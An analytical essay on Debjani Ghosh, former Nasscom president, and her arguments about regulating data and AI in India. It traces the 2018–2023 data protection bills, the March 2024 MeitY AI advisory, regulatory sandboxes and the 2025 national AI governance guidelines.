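# Debjani Ghosh on regulating AI in India

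## Debjani Ghosh and India's data protection and digital law debates, 2018 to 2023

Debjani Ghosh is an Indian technology executive who led Nasscom, the country's main technology industry association, from 2018 to 2024. She then moved to NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, which advises but does not make or enforce rules. She argues that India should put artificial intelligence (AI) to wide use first, and govern it with safeguards that the government can revise as it learns. She expressed parts of this view in interviews in 2019, when the debate in Delhi was mostly about personal data.

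Ghosh came to policy from the multinational chipmaker Intel. She joined it in 1996, when its Indian office had five people, and headed its South Asia business for five years after returning to India in 2012, as she recounted in Deloitte's *Ignite your AI curiosity with Debjani Ghosh*, an April 2023 interview. She also led the hardware makers' association MAIT, according to Nasscom's official profile, *Debjani Ghosh*. She became Nasscom's president on 2 April 2018, according to NIIT's *Speakers* page.

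Nasscom's succession notice, published in Electronics Buzz as *Rajesh Nambiar Appointed as nasscom President Designate*, gave November 2024 as the end of Ghosh's term as president. Storyboard18's *Debjani Ghosh moves on from Nasscom; Rajesh Nambiar to lead as president* (2024) reported her departure on 22 August of that year. Both described her as already a Distinguished Fellow at NITI Aayog, but neither gave the fellowship's start date. So for at least part of 2024 she represented the industry and advised the government at the same time. NITI Aayog's *Frontier Tech Hub* page also lists her as the unit's chief architect, and she later sat on the committee that drafted the national AI guidelines of 2025.

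Nasscom has more than 2,800 member companies, Indian and multinational, according to ISB's *Debjani Ghosh*. In the Deloitte interview, Ghosh named Wipro, HCL, TCS and Infosys among them, alongside small firms, start-ups and the Indian arms of global companies. Many members handle foreign customers' data for a living, so any rule on moving data across borders directly affects their business. A quotation from Ghosh in a Nasscom press release therefore mainly represents the association's position. Her unscripted interviews are better evidence of her own views, though she gave those as Nasscom's president too.

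### The IT Act and the vocabulary of regulation

India's basic law on online activity, the Information Technology Act of 2000 (IT Act), gave legal standing to electronic records, transactions and signatures. In its public consultation slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023*, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, 2023) counted 5.5 million Indians online when the Act was new and 850 million by 2023. It also listed gaps in the Act, including weak principles on privacy and no adequate rules for assessing high-risk automated decisions.

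Four terms recur in arguments about how to fill such gaps. Light-touch regulation imposes few binding duties and requires no official approval before a product's release; the state relies on existing law and companies' voluntary commitments. Risk-based regulation scales the duties to the harm a use could do, so software that diagnoses disease carries more duties than software that recommends songs. Self-regulation means an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed or temporary rules while the regulator watches. A government can combine these, for instance by leaving most software alone while putting strict duties on a few dangerous uses.

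Ghosh used several of these ideas in a March 2019 interview with Ethiraj (2019), *It's Hard Work But I Too Attend Future Skill Courses*. She called India's regulatory system outdated and said that "nobody knows how to regulate technology", neither government nor industry. She said the industry had done a lot of self-regulation in the past, but data was now at the centre of every conversation. She proposed consulting, trying something, seeing what worked and dropping what did not. She thought a rule meant to last 50 years was doomed. She wanted "a regulatory sandbox approach and mindset", a use of the term much broader than its usual meaning, because it would test the regulation itself as much as any company's product.

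Ghosh said regulation should "enable the ecosystem" without killing innovation or India's appeal as a place for research and development. But she did not say who decides that a rule has failed, or what protects people while it is being tried out. Her answer for companies, in the 2023 Deloitte interview, was that "you can't wait to be regulated to show you're trustworthy."

It is unclear how far Nasscom could enforce such a standard. In December 2018 its chairman, Rishad Premji, said in a joint interview with Ghosh, Mint's *Talent will define IT sector's battleground* (2018), that the association was not "the gatekeeper or police person" for individual companies. Its role was to spread good practice, which is a good deal weaker than self-regulation with penalties.

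### From the 2018 draft to the 2023 Act

India had no general law on personal data when Ghosh took office. The Supreme Court had affirmed privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and a committee under the former judge B.N. Srikrishna was preparing a bill. MeitY released the committee's draft on 27 July 2018.

Data localisation, a duty to keep data on servers inside the country, alarmed the industry most. Bailey and Parsheera (2019) recounted in *Data localisation in India* that the central bank had already ordered local storage of payments data in April 2018, and that supporters presented localisation as an answer to "data colonisation" by large foreign companies.

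Nasscom's *Questionnaire for Members on Protection of Personal Data Bill, 2018* reproduced the draft's clauses. Clause 40 required every organisation that decides how personal data is used to keep at least one copy in India. It also let the government designate "critical personal data", which organisations could process only in India. Clause 41 set conditions for sending other data abroad. For example, a company could do so with the person's consent if a new Data Protection Authority had approved the contract terms or the government had approved the destination. An unlawful transfer could cost the company 150 million rupees or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

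Nasscom replied within three days, jointly with the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), its sister body for data protection. In Nasscom's *Updated Summary* (2018), the two welcomed the framework as a whole but warned that compulsory localisation was "likely to become a trade barrier in the key markets". They argued that start-ups expanding abroad might lose access to global cloud platforms and would face similar barriers in new markets. DSCI's Rama Vedashree, a member of the Srikrishna committee, had attached a note of dissent to its report.

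The cost argument was plausible, because local servers are a fixed expense. *India's First Data Protection Bill Is Riddled with Problems*, a 2018 press article, made the same point, that large firms might be able to afford them but small ones would find India unattractive. But Nasscom gave no figure in its July statement. In its questionnaire, it asked members how the storage rules would affect the cost of their services, and promised to keep the replies confidential. It also asked, probably more usefully, whether the government could get the data it needed for national security without localisation.

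Ghosh was milder than her organisation. In the Mint interview she called the intent of the Srikrishna report good and said a strong law would help businesses as well as consumers and strengthen India's position in trade negotiations. She accepted the aim of localisation, which she described as access to data, and said only that "whether it is the most secure tactic" had to be debated. Premji took the sharper line given in the title of Business Standard's *Mandate for localisation should not stifle innovation*. No statement by Ghosh on what localisation would cost small firms has come to light.

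The government introduced a revised bill in Parliament on 11 December 2019. In a Nasscom-DSCI statement, Ghosh said she was "happy that the voice of the industry has been heard" and that a few areas needed more clarity. Among the gains the statement listed, the government had dropped the rule requiring local copies of ordinary personal data and the conditions on sending that data abroad. The bill also required the Data Protection Authority to create a sandbox for AI and other new technology. Ghosh had called for a sandbox approach nine months earlier, though nothing public connects her remark to the clause.

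The bill kept localisation for "sensitive" personal data, which included financial data. Companies could send this data abroad but had to keep storing it in India. The bill also let the government order companies to hand over non-personal data, which does not identify anyone, for use in planning public services. Nasscom objected that the bill did not protect intellectual property or business secrets in non-personal data.

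In its submissions to the parliamentary committee examining the bill, Nasscom (2020) asked for a definition of sensitive data based on risk instead of broad categories. It was worried about everyday administration. For example, an employer that checks attendance by fingerprint processes biometric data, which the bill allowed only with explicit consent. Nasscom also wanted the committee to reconsider the criminal offences, and it proposed "co-regulation", under which the law would require an independent regulator to consult the industry and other regulators.

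The committee reported on 16 December 2021 and took the opposite view on scope. It held that personal and non-personal data cannot be cleanly separated, so one law and one regulator should cover both, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*. It also wanted companies to report every breach of personal data within 72 hours. In IT Voice's *NASSCOM's Statement*, Ghosh singled out the wider scope as needing "further deliberation". In the rest of the statement, Nasscom and DSCI criticised "stringent data localisation policies" and welcomed the committee's proposals for a phased start and for admitting start-ups to the sandbox.

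They also complained that the government could exempt its own agencies without sufficient checks. Civil liberties groups did too, but Nasscom had a commercial reason. Indian firms want foreign regulators to judge India's protections adequate so that foreign customers' data can flow in freely, and unchecked state access makes that judgement less likely.

The government withdrew the bill on 3 August 2022, according to the law firm JSA (2022). The minister attributed the withdrawal to the committee's 81 proposed amendments to the 99-section bill, Business Standard's *Centre withdraws Personal Data Protection Bill, industry disappointed* (2022) reported. Nasscom urged the government to learn from how other countries' privacy laws had worked, according to The Hindu's *Consider global learnings for new data protection law, Nasscom urges govt*. No comment from Ghosh on the withdrawal was found.

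A much shorter draft followed in November 2022, leaving out non-personal data, criminal penalties and the duty to store data in India. Lele reports in *Nasscom hails draft data protection bill for dropping contentious rules* that Nasscom welcomed all three omissions. In its comments on the draft, Nasscom (2023) asked for the law to take effect in stages, for security duties proportionate to risk, and for several legal routes for data transfers, including standard contract clauses. It also wanted the law to restrict companies by banning deceptive ways of collecting consent and stating that they should collect only the data they need.

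Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, or DPDP Act, in August 2023, and it received the president's assent on 11 August. Ghosh called its passage "a landmark moment" and praised the government's consultation, in TimesTech's *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Bill Paves the Way*. Her own words there do not touch on localisation, small firms or AI. Those points come from the accompanying list of recommendations that Nasscom counted as met. Set against the text of the Act, and against what Nasscom had asked for earlier, the result looks like this:

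| What Nasscom asked for | What the 2023 Act provides |
|---|---|
| No general duty to store data in India | Met: companies may send data abroad unless the government restricts a named country (section 16) |
| Several legal routes for transfers, such as standard contract clauses | Not adopted, though companies need them less when transfers are open by default |
| Lighter duties for start-ups | Partly met: the government may exempt start-ups from some duties, but need not |
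| Relief for firms processing foreigners' data under contract | Largely met: their main remaining duty is to keep the data secure |
| Freedom to train AI on public data | Met for data that people published themselves or that a law made public |
| No criminal offences and no rules on non-personal data | Met |
| Notices in English and one other language | Not met: people may choose English or any of the constitution's 22 scheduled languages (section 5) |
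| Checks on the state's power to exempt its own agencies | Not met: the government keeps a broad power (section 17) |

Nasscom got most of what it wanted on its central commercial demands. Its lobbying may not have decided the outcome, since foreign technology companies wanted much the same on localisation and the government had its own reasons for a shorter law. The final law omitted the sandbox, the one element of the earlier bills that matched Ghosh's own vocabulary.

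The Act then did not operate for two years because it first needed rules. According to *The practicalities of implementing India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (Singh, Inuganti and Sahay, 2026), MeitY notified the rules on 13 November 2025, and the main duties on companies begin 18 months later, on 13 May 2027. The Delhi government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* gives 14 May as the start date. The minister has said he wants to shorten the transition, according to IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era*.

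Data localisation became an issue again during the rule-making, after Ghosh had left Nasscom. The 2025 draft rules provided for limits on cross-border transfers by "significant data fiduciaries", the organisations whose data processing the government considers most consequential. Storyboard18's *NASSCOM opposes DPDPA rules on cross-border data transfer restrictions* (2025) reported that Nasscom opposed the limits, citing investment and compliance costs.

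### The Digital India Act

While the data bill was moving towards passage, MeitY also proposed replacing the IT Act with a Digital India Act, and presented the plan in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. In its slides, the ministry called for the "definition and regulation of hi-risk AI systems" through a legal framework for testing their quality. Testing would also cover algorithmic accountability, security vulnerabilities, and the use of AI to target advertisements and moderate content. The ministry also proposed periodic risk assessments by digital companies and rights for users against automated decisions. It did not define "high-risk" or say whether a company would need approval before releasing such a system. The second omission is important because a law that required approval could not have been called light-touch.

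Parts of the plan were close to what Ghosh had asked for in 2019. MeitY wanted an "evolvable" law, with general principles in the statute and detail in rules that officials could update quickly. But officials could tighten those rules as easily as loosen them, and in its slides MeitY promised both to safeguard innovation in AI and to regulate it.

No statement by Ghosh on the Digital India Act has come to light. In February 2023, Nasscom told a parliamentary committee that some proposed amendments to the IT Act belonged in the larger effort to replace it with the new Act, according to a Nasscom policy update (2023). That comment did not address the AI clause, but Nasscom had already endorsed risk-based rules for AI in principle. In December 2020 it suggested that NITI Aayog consider a five-level model from a German ethics commission, and it called for a market of independent auditors to check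 high-risk uses, according to a reposted Nasscom summary.

The government itself wavered on whether to regulate AI. In April 2023, a month after the Bengaluru presentation, it told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". Carnegie India (2024) cited this reversal as one of several swings between a hands-off and a more interventionist approach. In May, officials were again promising strict treatment of high-risk AI, with a first draft of the bill due in early June (Parul, 2023, *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation*).

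Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) wrote in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the government had still not circulated a draft. In July 2026, Nadkarni (2026) wrote in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the overhaul of the IT Act had "been in the works for a while".

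## Her case against regulating AI early, 2023 to 2024

MeitY had not published a draft of the Digital India Act by early 2024, and Ghosh thought India was already talking too much about regulation. She said so in a speech in New Delhi that February and in a March interview with the Taiwanese technology news outlet DIGITIMES Asia, published as *End the AI hype and get deploying, says India's NASSCOM President*. The Economic Times covered the speech, and CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* (2024) quotes it at some length.

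Ghosh argues that India must raise productivity to become a developed country by 2047, and that AI can help only if ordinary industries use it at scale. She thinks they do not, because governments and companies are preoccupied with a debate about regulation that is driven by fear. She also argues that this debate cannot reach a useful conclusion soon, because AI changes faster than anyone can decide what to regulate.

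She still said in the speech that "we have to have a governance framework", but that "at best you can regulate for the next five months". She wanted regulators to adopt sandboxes as a mainstream method.

### "Distract the government"

"The best way to distract the government is to get them focused on regulation," Ghosh said in the speech, adding that officials would need "years and years" to work out what to do. Because she headed an industry lobby, the remark is easy to misread as advice to keep the ministry busy drafting rules so that it leaves companies alone.

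The rest of the speech makes that reading unlikely. She complained that everyone was "caught up in this massive debate of regulation" when they should be racing to unlock AI's potential. Medial's summary of the Economic Times story, *Excessive focus on regulation will hamper India's AI potential*, also presents the remark as a warning about delay. She most likely meant that drafting rules would use up official attention that India needed for deployment. The remark shows that she expected the government to move slowly, but it is not evidence that Nasscom was trying to stall a law or that Ghosh wanted no governance.

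That low expectation is hard to reconcile with her five-month horizon, because a ministry that takes years to settle a rule cannot replace it twice a year. If the work does take years, that is also a reason to start early.

### Known harms and a moving target

Ghosh's claim that "none of us know what to regulate, because AI is changing on us" is fairly strong when applied to rules for the technology itself. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) draws on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. One expert compared regulating AI to regulating operating systems, and others found that AI systems fit badly into the IT Act's categories of "intermediary" and "publisher". The European Union had to add rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. In *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial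 Intelligence*, Mehra (2023) expected that a comprehensive Indian law passed in a hurry would quickly go out of date.

The claim is much weaker for particular uses of AI. Deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic video or audio of real people, were already a recognised problem. In January 2024, about five weeks before Ghosh's speech, Nasscom's own chairperson, Rajesh Nambiar, called them a "real concern" and said tackling them would take regulation as well as cooperation within the industry, according to Rediff's *Deepfakes* (2024). Lending is another example, because a model that learns from past loan decisions can learn to turn down people from particular communities. A banking regulator can prohibit that result without predicting what the next model will look like.

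The usual reply is that existing law covers such harms. In February 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that it had used existing law to deal with deepfakes (Rajya Sabha, 2024). In December 2023 it had directed platforms to meet their duties under the IT Act's rules, and a platform that failed would lose its exemption from liability for what users post. A post on Nasscom's community site divides the harms of generative AI into "covered" ones, such as fraud, impersonation and defamation, and new ones, such as copyright infringement and easier access to harmful information. On this view, AI worsens the covered harms but does not create them, so lawmakers should concentrate on the new ones.

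Ghosh seems to have held a similar view. Medial's page summarises a second Economic Times article, in which she described a government committee's recommendation to adjust existing regulations instead of regulating the technology itself. If that summary is accurate, she did have an idea of what to regulate, namely applications.

The reply works better for deepfakes than for lending. The target of a deepfake can usually see it and go to court. Judges have heard such cases under older legal doctrines, though Verma and Luthra observe in *Regulation By Injunction* (2026) that AI reached the courts before Indian law had fully decided how to govern it. A borrower who is refused a loan may never learn that a model made the decision, let alone that it treats her community differently. The Reserve Bank of India's fair practices code has barred lenders from discriminating by sex, caste or religion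 since 2003. But that prohibition does little unless someone has to test the model for discrimination, and a duty to test would be a new rule aimed at a clear problem.

Waiting also has a drawback, because companies and agencies come to rely on practices the law has not yet addressed. For example, the government began issuing numbers under Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, in 2010 but passed the governing law only in 2016, when about a billion people had enrolled. In 2018, the Supreme Court struck down private companies' use of the system under that law. By then, banks and phone companies had built customer checks around Aadhaar, and Parliament restored voluntary use the following year.

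Early rules carry the opposite risk of targeting the wrong thing, as the European example suggests. But AI's instability is not enough to establish Ghosh's case. Mohanty and Sahu cite a government economic adviser who also regarded AI as a complex, adapting system and concluded that it needed "proactive regulatory intervention". Ghosh's premise is a reason to make rules revisable and to start with narrow ones, but not to leave uses unregulated when people can already describe their harms.

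### Debate and deployment

Ghosh cited an IBM report as evidence that deployment was lagging. She said fewer than 35% of companies worldwide were using AI effectively, which she called a "terribly low number". The closest match is IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2022*, in which 35% of companies reported using AI in their business. IBM asked about use, so "effectively" seems to be her addition.

The figure was also nearly two years old. IBM's next edition, published in January 2024, a month before her speech, reported active use at 42% of companies with more than 1,000 employees, and at 59% in India. The two editions are not directly comparable because the later one left out smaller firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* reported that 88% of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, though only about a third had begun to scale it across the company.

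The McKinsey result supports Ghosh's claim to DIGITIMES Asia that the world had many good pilots but little use at scale. It does not support her explanation for this. Respondents to IBM's 2022 survey most often blamed a lack of skills, high prices and a shortage of tools for holding AI back. India's large firms led IBM's later survey while the regulatory debate was under way. The government also promoted AI while trying to regulate it. In March 2024 it launched a five-year AI mission worth 103 billion rupees (about $1.3 billion) and issued the strictest AI instruction it had yet attempted.

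Regulatory uncertainty may still put off some buyers, particularly in banking and health care, where mistakes have serious consequences. Ghosh gave no example of this in either appearance, and clear rules would reduce the uncertainty more than having no rules would.

### Fear and existential risk

In the DIGITIMES Asia interview, Ghosh worried that governments were looking at regulation "through a lens of existential risk", the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. She wanted them to use a "lens of opportunity", with "the right oversight". In February she had argued that people who think about AI with fear will not start working out how to deploy it at scale.

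She gave no reason to think the danger was small. She was arguing about priorities, and many people in developing countries shared her view. In *India's AI Strategy*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) expected India's light-touch approach to appeal to countries that did not want the rich world's "obsession" with existential risk to hold them back. But they noted that India had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the safety risks of the most advanced models in November 2023, and that its minister had said there that innovation should not get ahead of regulation.

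Her objection also did not apply to most of what India was considering. MeitY's plan for the Digital India Act covered high-risk systems and automated decisions, and its December 2023 advisory covered unlawful content and deepfakes. People can support these measures without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Deepfakes were again a main concern when the minister promised a consultation paper on AI regulation in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

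The disagreement over priorities has since sharpened. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) still considered wider adoption and managing its consequences a more immediate concern for India, because the country is not building the most advanced models. A contributor to The India Forum (2026) took the threat from superintelligent AI seriously and called it unwise for India to "sleepwalk into AI adoption". The writer also accused AI's promoters of using fear themselves, by telling people to adopt AI at once or "be declared incompetent".

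The analysts' point is a good reason for India to spend less effort than the United States on rules for training frontier models, but not to ignore what those models can do, since Indian companies and agencies will use them wherever they were built.

### India's need for productivity

Ghosh argued that economic growth "is a function of labor and productivity". If the workforce grows by 1% a year and output per worker by 5%, the economy grows by about 6%. Countries with ageing populations, such as Japan, cannot add workers, so they have to raise output per worker. She at one point grouped India with them, although she had said earlier in the interview that its labour force is young. Her case for India rests instead on her goal of a $30 trillion economy by 2047.

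That goal would require India's economy to grow from roughly $3.6 trillion in 2023 to $30 trillion, or by more than 9% a year in dollar terms, including inflation and exchange-rate changes. Ghosh said Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% boost in productivity from AI, but the bank's April 2023 forecast was for a 7% rise in global GDP over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. On those numbers, AI would supply only a small part of the growth she wanted, though the forecast may be too low because AI systems have become far more capable since then.

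A need for productivity is a reason to use AI widely, but it is a reason to delay rules only if rules reduce useful adoption. Her own favourite precedent, India's digital public infrastructure, suggests that they need not. Saying that she spoke personally and not for Nasscom, she told DIGITIMES Asia that the world could learn from these shared systems, on which banks, companies and agencies build services. She credited their success to openness and "trusted technology". The payments part grew under the supervision of the central bank, which has had statutory power over payment systems since 2007. Regulation evidently did not stop it from reaching hundreds of millions of people, and may have helped them trust it.

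### Would early rules stifle start-ups?

Many people in Indian industry say that strict rules would stifle innovation. This was the predominant view among the people Mohanty and Sahu consulted, and none of their industry interviewees supported a standalone AI law. In early 2020, Nasscom's chief strategy officer, Sangeeta Gupta, told The Hindu that governments should let new technologies mature before regulating them. However, one scholar told Mohanty and Sahu that the argument was a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies.

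In the published accounts of the speech and the interview, Ghosh herself did not claim that early rules would stifle start-ups. She told DIGITIMES Asia that India had about 31,000 technology start-ups, of which about 3,000 were in "deep tech", meaning firms built on new science or engineering. She wanted at least 10,000 deep-tech start-ups by the end of the decade. She said this would take patient investors, access to markets and mentoring, and she called funding "the biggest challenge". She did not list regulation as an obstacle, perhaps because the interviewer had asked how Nasscom helps start-ups, but the omission is still notable because she criticised regulation at length in the same interview.

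The argument that early regulation would stifle innovation has a sound economic basis in fixed costs. Suppose a risk assessment costs 5 million rupees. That is 10% of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of 50 million rupees, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of 50 billion. Vision IAS's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a summary of a chapter in the government's 2026 Economic Survey, includes the same concern that large, cash-rich firms abroad can absorb such costs more easily than India's smaller innovators.

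How much this matters depends on whom the rules cover. Ghosh's best example was a start-up whose system finds faults in tyres and now runs on eight factory lines at the manufacturer CEAT. Risk-based rules would barely affect it, but they would have more effect on the start-ups she mentioned in health care and education.

Some of the best outside evidence comes from Europe's general data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their long-run economic model of app demand and entry, the law cut app use and consumer benefit by about a third. The loss comes largely from apps that nobody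 launched, because developers can't tell in advance which ones will succeed.

The result transfers only partly to AI. The GDPR applies to almost any app that handles personal data, and many apps are small free products that their makers will abandon if costs rise modestly. A rule limited to high-risk AI would reach fewer firms, often ones selling costly services to businesses. The study also doesn't put a value on privacy, so the departure of an app that misused data counts as a loss. And the GDPR was a broad law that took effect after a two-year transition, unlike an early, narrow rule for a new technology. The study is strong evidence against broad duties for everyone, but much weaker evidence against strict duties for a few dangerous uses.

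### The March 2024 advisory

Two weeks after reports of Ghosh's speech, MeitY gave an example of the kind of rule the industry feared. A general election was approaching, with voting from 19 April to 1 June. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* recounted that the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had recently objected publicly to an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi from Google's Gemini chatbot and, after Google replied, insisted that platforms were not exempt from the law.

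On 1 March MeitY issued *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), an advisory to all "intermediaries or platforms". It required them to obtain the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet", and to label the output as possibly wrong. It also required them to keep their systems free of bias and discrimination and to prevent any threat to the electoral process. Companies whose tools could produce deepfakes had to mark the material with permanent identifying data. MeitY wanted immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days.

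The permission requirement was the opposite of light-touch regulation. MeitY did not define "unreliable" or say who would grant permission, by what test or how quickly. Since every large language model makes mistakes, a cautious lawyer could have read the advisory as covering all of them. Its legal force was also doubtful because, as IAPP noted, advisories are not binding in Indian law. However, MeitY reminded companies that breaches of the IT Act could lead to prosecution.

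Start-ups reacted angrily. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that only large platforms needed permission and start-ups did not, as Lokmat Times' *Advisory on need for permission for AI deployment not applicable to startups* (2024) reported. But the advisory's text did not make that exception, and MeitY did not add it to the replacement, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2024).

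On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and the status reports. It kept the warnings about unreliable output, the labels for synthetic media, and the provisions on bias and elections. A writer for CeRAI, a research centre on responsible AI, called the original advisory's aims timely but thought the reversal showed a need for more consultation.

Some consultation had just taken place. On 27 February, three days before the first advisory, Nasscom held a closed workshop on reducing the harms of synthetic media for officials, including some from MeitY, according to its March newsletter (Nasscom (2024)). In its April newsletter, Nasscom (2024) described the revised advisory without praising or criticising it. There is no known comment by Ghosh on either version.

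The episode supports her on one important point, since officials acted quickly on a technology they had not defined and chose a requirement they could not explain. Start-ups would have borne much of the burden of an approval system, whatever the minister intended. Yet MeitY corrected the mistake in two weeks, not the "years and years" she predicted, and the parts it kept dealt with harms people could already name.

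The advisory also shows a weakness in the case for waiting to regulate. India had no AI law in March 2024, yet the ministry still demanded that companies get government permission, using rules written for online platforms. One official told Mohanty and Sahu that another agency had influenced the advisory and that it was not MeitY's own idea. A statute with definitions, a consultation period and a named decision-maker would have made such an order harder to issue.

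## From industry codes to national guidelines, 2023 to 2025

On 6 June 2023, nine months before MeitY's March 2024 advisory, Nasscom issued guidelines on generative AI (AI that creates text, images, audio or video), according to Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI*. Nasscom wanted to prevent harms including misinformation, intellectual property infringement and plagiarism in academic research.

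Nasscom asked researchers, developers and users to show reasonable caution, foresight, transparency and accountability, Communications Today reported. Researchers and developers also had to assess risks thoroughly and keep internal oversight of a system throughout its life. A company building a medical chatbot, for example, would check for dangerous answers before launch and keep checking afterwards.

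Frontline described these duties as "normative obligations", but Nasscom set no penalty for ignoring them. Its next steps were to publicise the guidelines, write guidance for particular uses and expand its responsible-AI resource kit. MediaNama (2023) wondered how companies and researchers would implement the guidelines, "if at all".

Nasscom later produced a fuller code, *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India*, with the law firm Anand and Anand. The playbook called voluntary adherence "critical", partly because it would prepare companies for "evolving regulations". This is a more modest claim than saying codes can replace law.

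A Nasscom survey of more than 500 senior executives provides some evidence of uptake. Nearly 60% said their companies had mature responsible-AI practices or had taken formal steps towards them, according to DT Next's *Indian biz gearing up for responsible AI adoption*. About 30% reported basic awareness but no formal strategy. However, the first figure includes companies that had only started on safeguards, and the executives were describing their own firms.

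### Sandboxes as mainstream regulation

In her February 2024 speech, Ghosh called on regulators to adopt the sandbox as mainstream regulation instead of treating it as a proof of concept "on the sidelines", CIOTechOutlook reported. If rules go out of date within five months, as she had argued, regulators need a permanent way to work out what should replace them.

A company enters a sandbox by applying to the regulator. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, it usually has to show that its technology is mature enough to test, that it works in a field of public interest, and that it will share what it learns. The regulator then picks a small cohort, often four to twenty organisations, and agrees the terms of each trial. For example, a start-up with a loan-scoring model might be allowed to score 5,000 applicants if a bank employee reviews every refusal.

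The trial can last from three months to two years. Nabil explains that during this time the company deals regularly with the regulator and may get guidance, faster registration or a waiver from specific rules. When the trial ends, the special terms lapse, and the company must meet the ordinary rules or withdraw the product. The regulator can use the results to change those rules. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), has run a sandbox for financial technology since 2019.

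With cohorts of this size, sandboxes are unlikely to become the main route to market. A regulator that admitted 20 start-ups twice a year would need 75 years to cover India's roughly 3,000 deep-tech start-ups. Several regulators could share the work, and many of the start-ups would not need a sandbox, but most products would still reach customers without one. Her proposal makes more sense as a way to write better rules for companies outside the sandbox, which is close to what she had in mind in 2019.

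The evidence for regulatory sandboxes is thin. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) reviewed a decade of experience since Britain's financial regulator opened the first prominent one. She found that sandboxes help the technology firms that take part. But the available studies contain no evidence about how sandboxes affect regulation more broadly, or whether the resulting products benefit anyone else.

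Short-lived rules also leave companies uncertain. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system to use for ten years wants to know which duties will apply in the second year. A start-up that redesigns its product to satisfy one rule may have to redesign it again when that rule expires. The industry's fixed-cost argument against early regulation therefore also applies to rules that keep changing.

Ghosh did not answer this objection in the published accounts of the speech. A reasonable answer would be to keep the goal fixed and revise the method. The law could permanently forbid lenders to refuse people because of their caste, while the regulator updated the required statistical test every year or two, with notice. Five months is too short even for updating the test, because many sandbox trials last longer, so a rule could expire before its trial had finished. She probably meant the figure as a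 contrast with rules written for 50 years, not as a timetable.

### The drafting of the national guidelines

Around this time Ghosh also became involved in the government's own work on AI rules. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser, and the group later formed a sub-committee on AI governance. An annexe to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) lists Ghosh as a member of the sub-committee, along with Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT.

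MeitY published the sub-committee's draft for comment in January 2025. Ghosh had left Nasscom by then, though she probably still led it during some of the drafting. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions.

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Ghosh and Sharma were members again, so all three people credited with the draft helped review the public comments on it. The other members included the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, several officials, and Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote the Carnegie India study of Indian views on AI regulation. No member came from a consumer or civil liberties organisation.

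MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a newspaper report reposted by LexisNexis, described them as a "significantly changed revision" of the January draft. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) stressed the continuity, since both documents take a principles-based approach and the Guidelines try to put the draft into practice. No public record shows who on the committee proposed what, so the Guidelines are weak evidence of Ghosh's personal views.

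### What the Guidelines recommend

The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the RBI:

- Trust is the Foundation: AI will not spread widely unless people trust the technology, its makers and its supervisors.
- People First: humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over Restraint: governance should encourage people to adopt AI.
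- Fairness and Equity: developers should test systems for discrimination, especially against marginalised groups.
- Accountability: responsibility should depend on a company's role, the risk of harm and the care it took.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, where that is technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of failures and use resources sparingly.

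The third principle has attracted attention because of its title, but its wording is more cautious: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this means that if two rules protect borrowers equally well, the regulator should choose the one that hinders lenders less. It doesn't cover the usual dispute, in which a stricter rule would protect people better. In practice it probably puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the stricter rule, particularly as the committee also told regulators to prioritise "real and present harm".

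The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. It wanted sector regulators to govern the uses of AI under existing laws and to avoid compulsory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". That would have ruled out most of the permission system that MeitY briefly demanded in March 2024.

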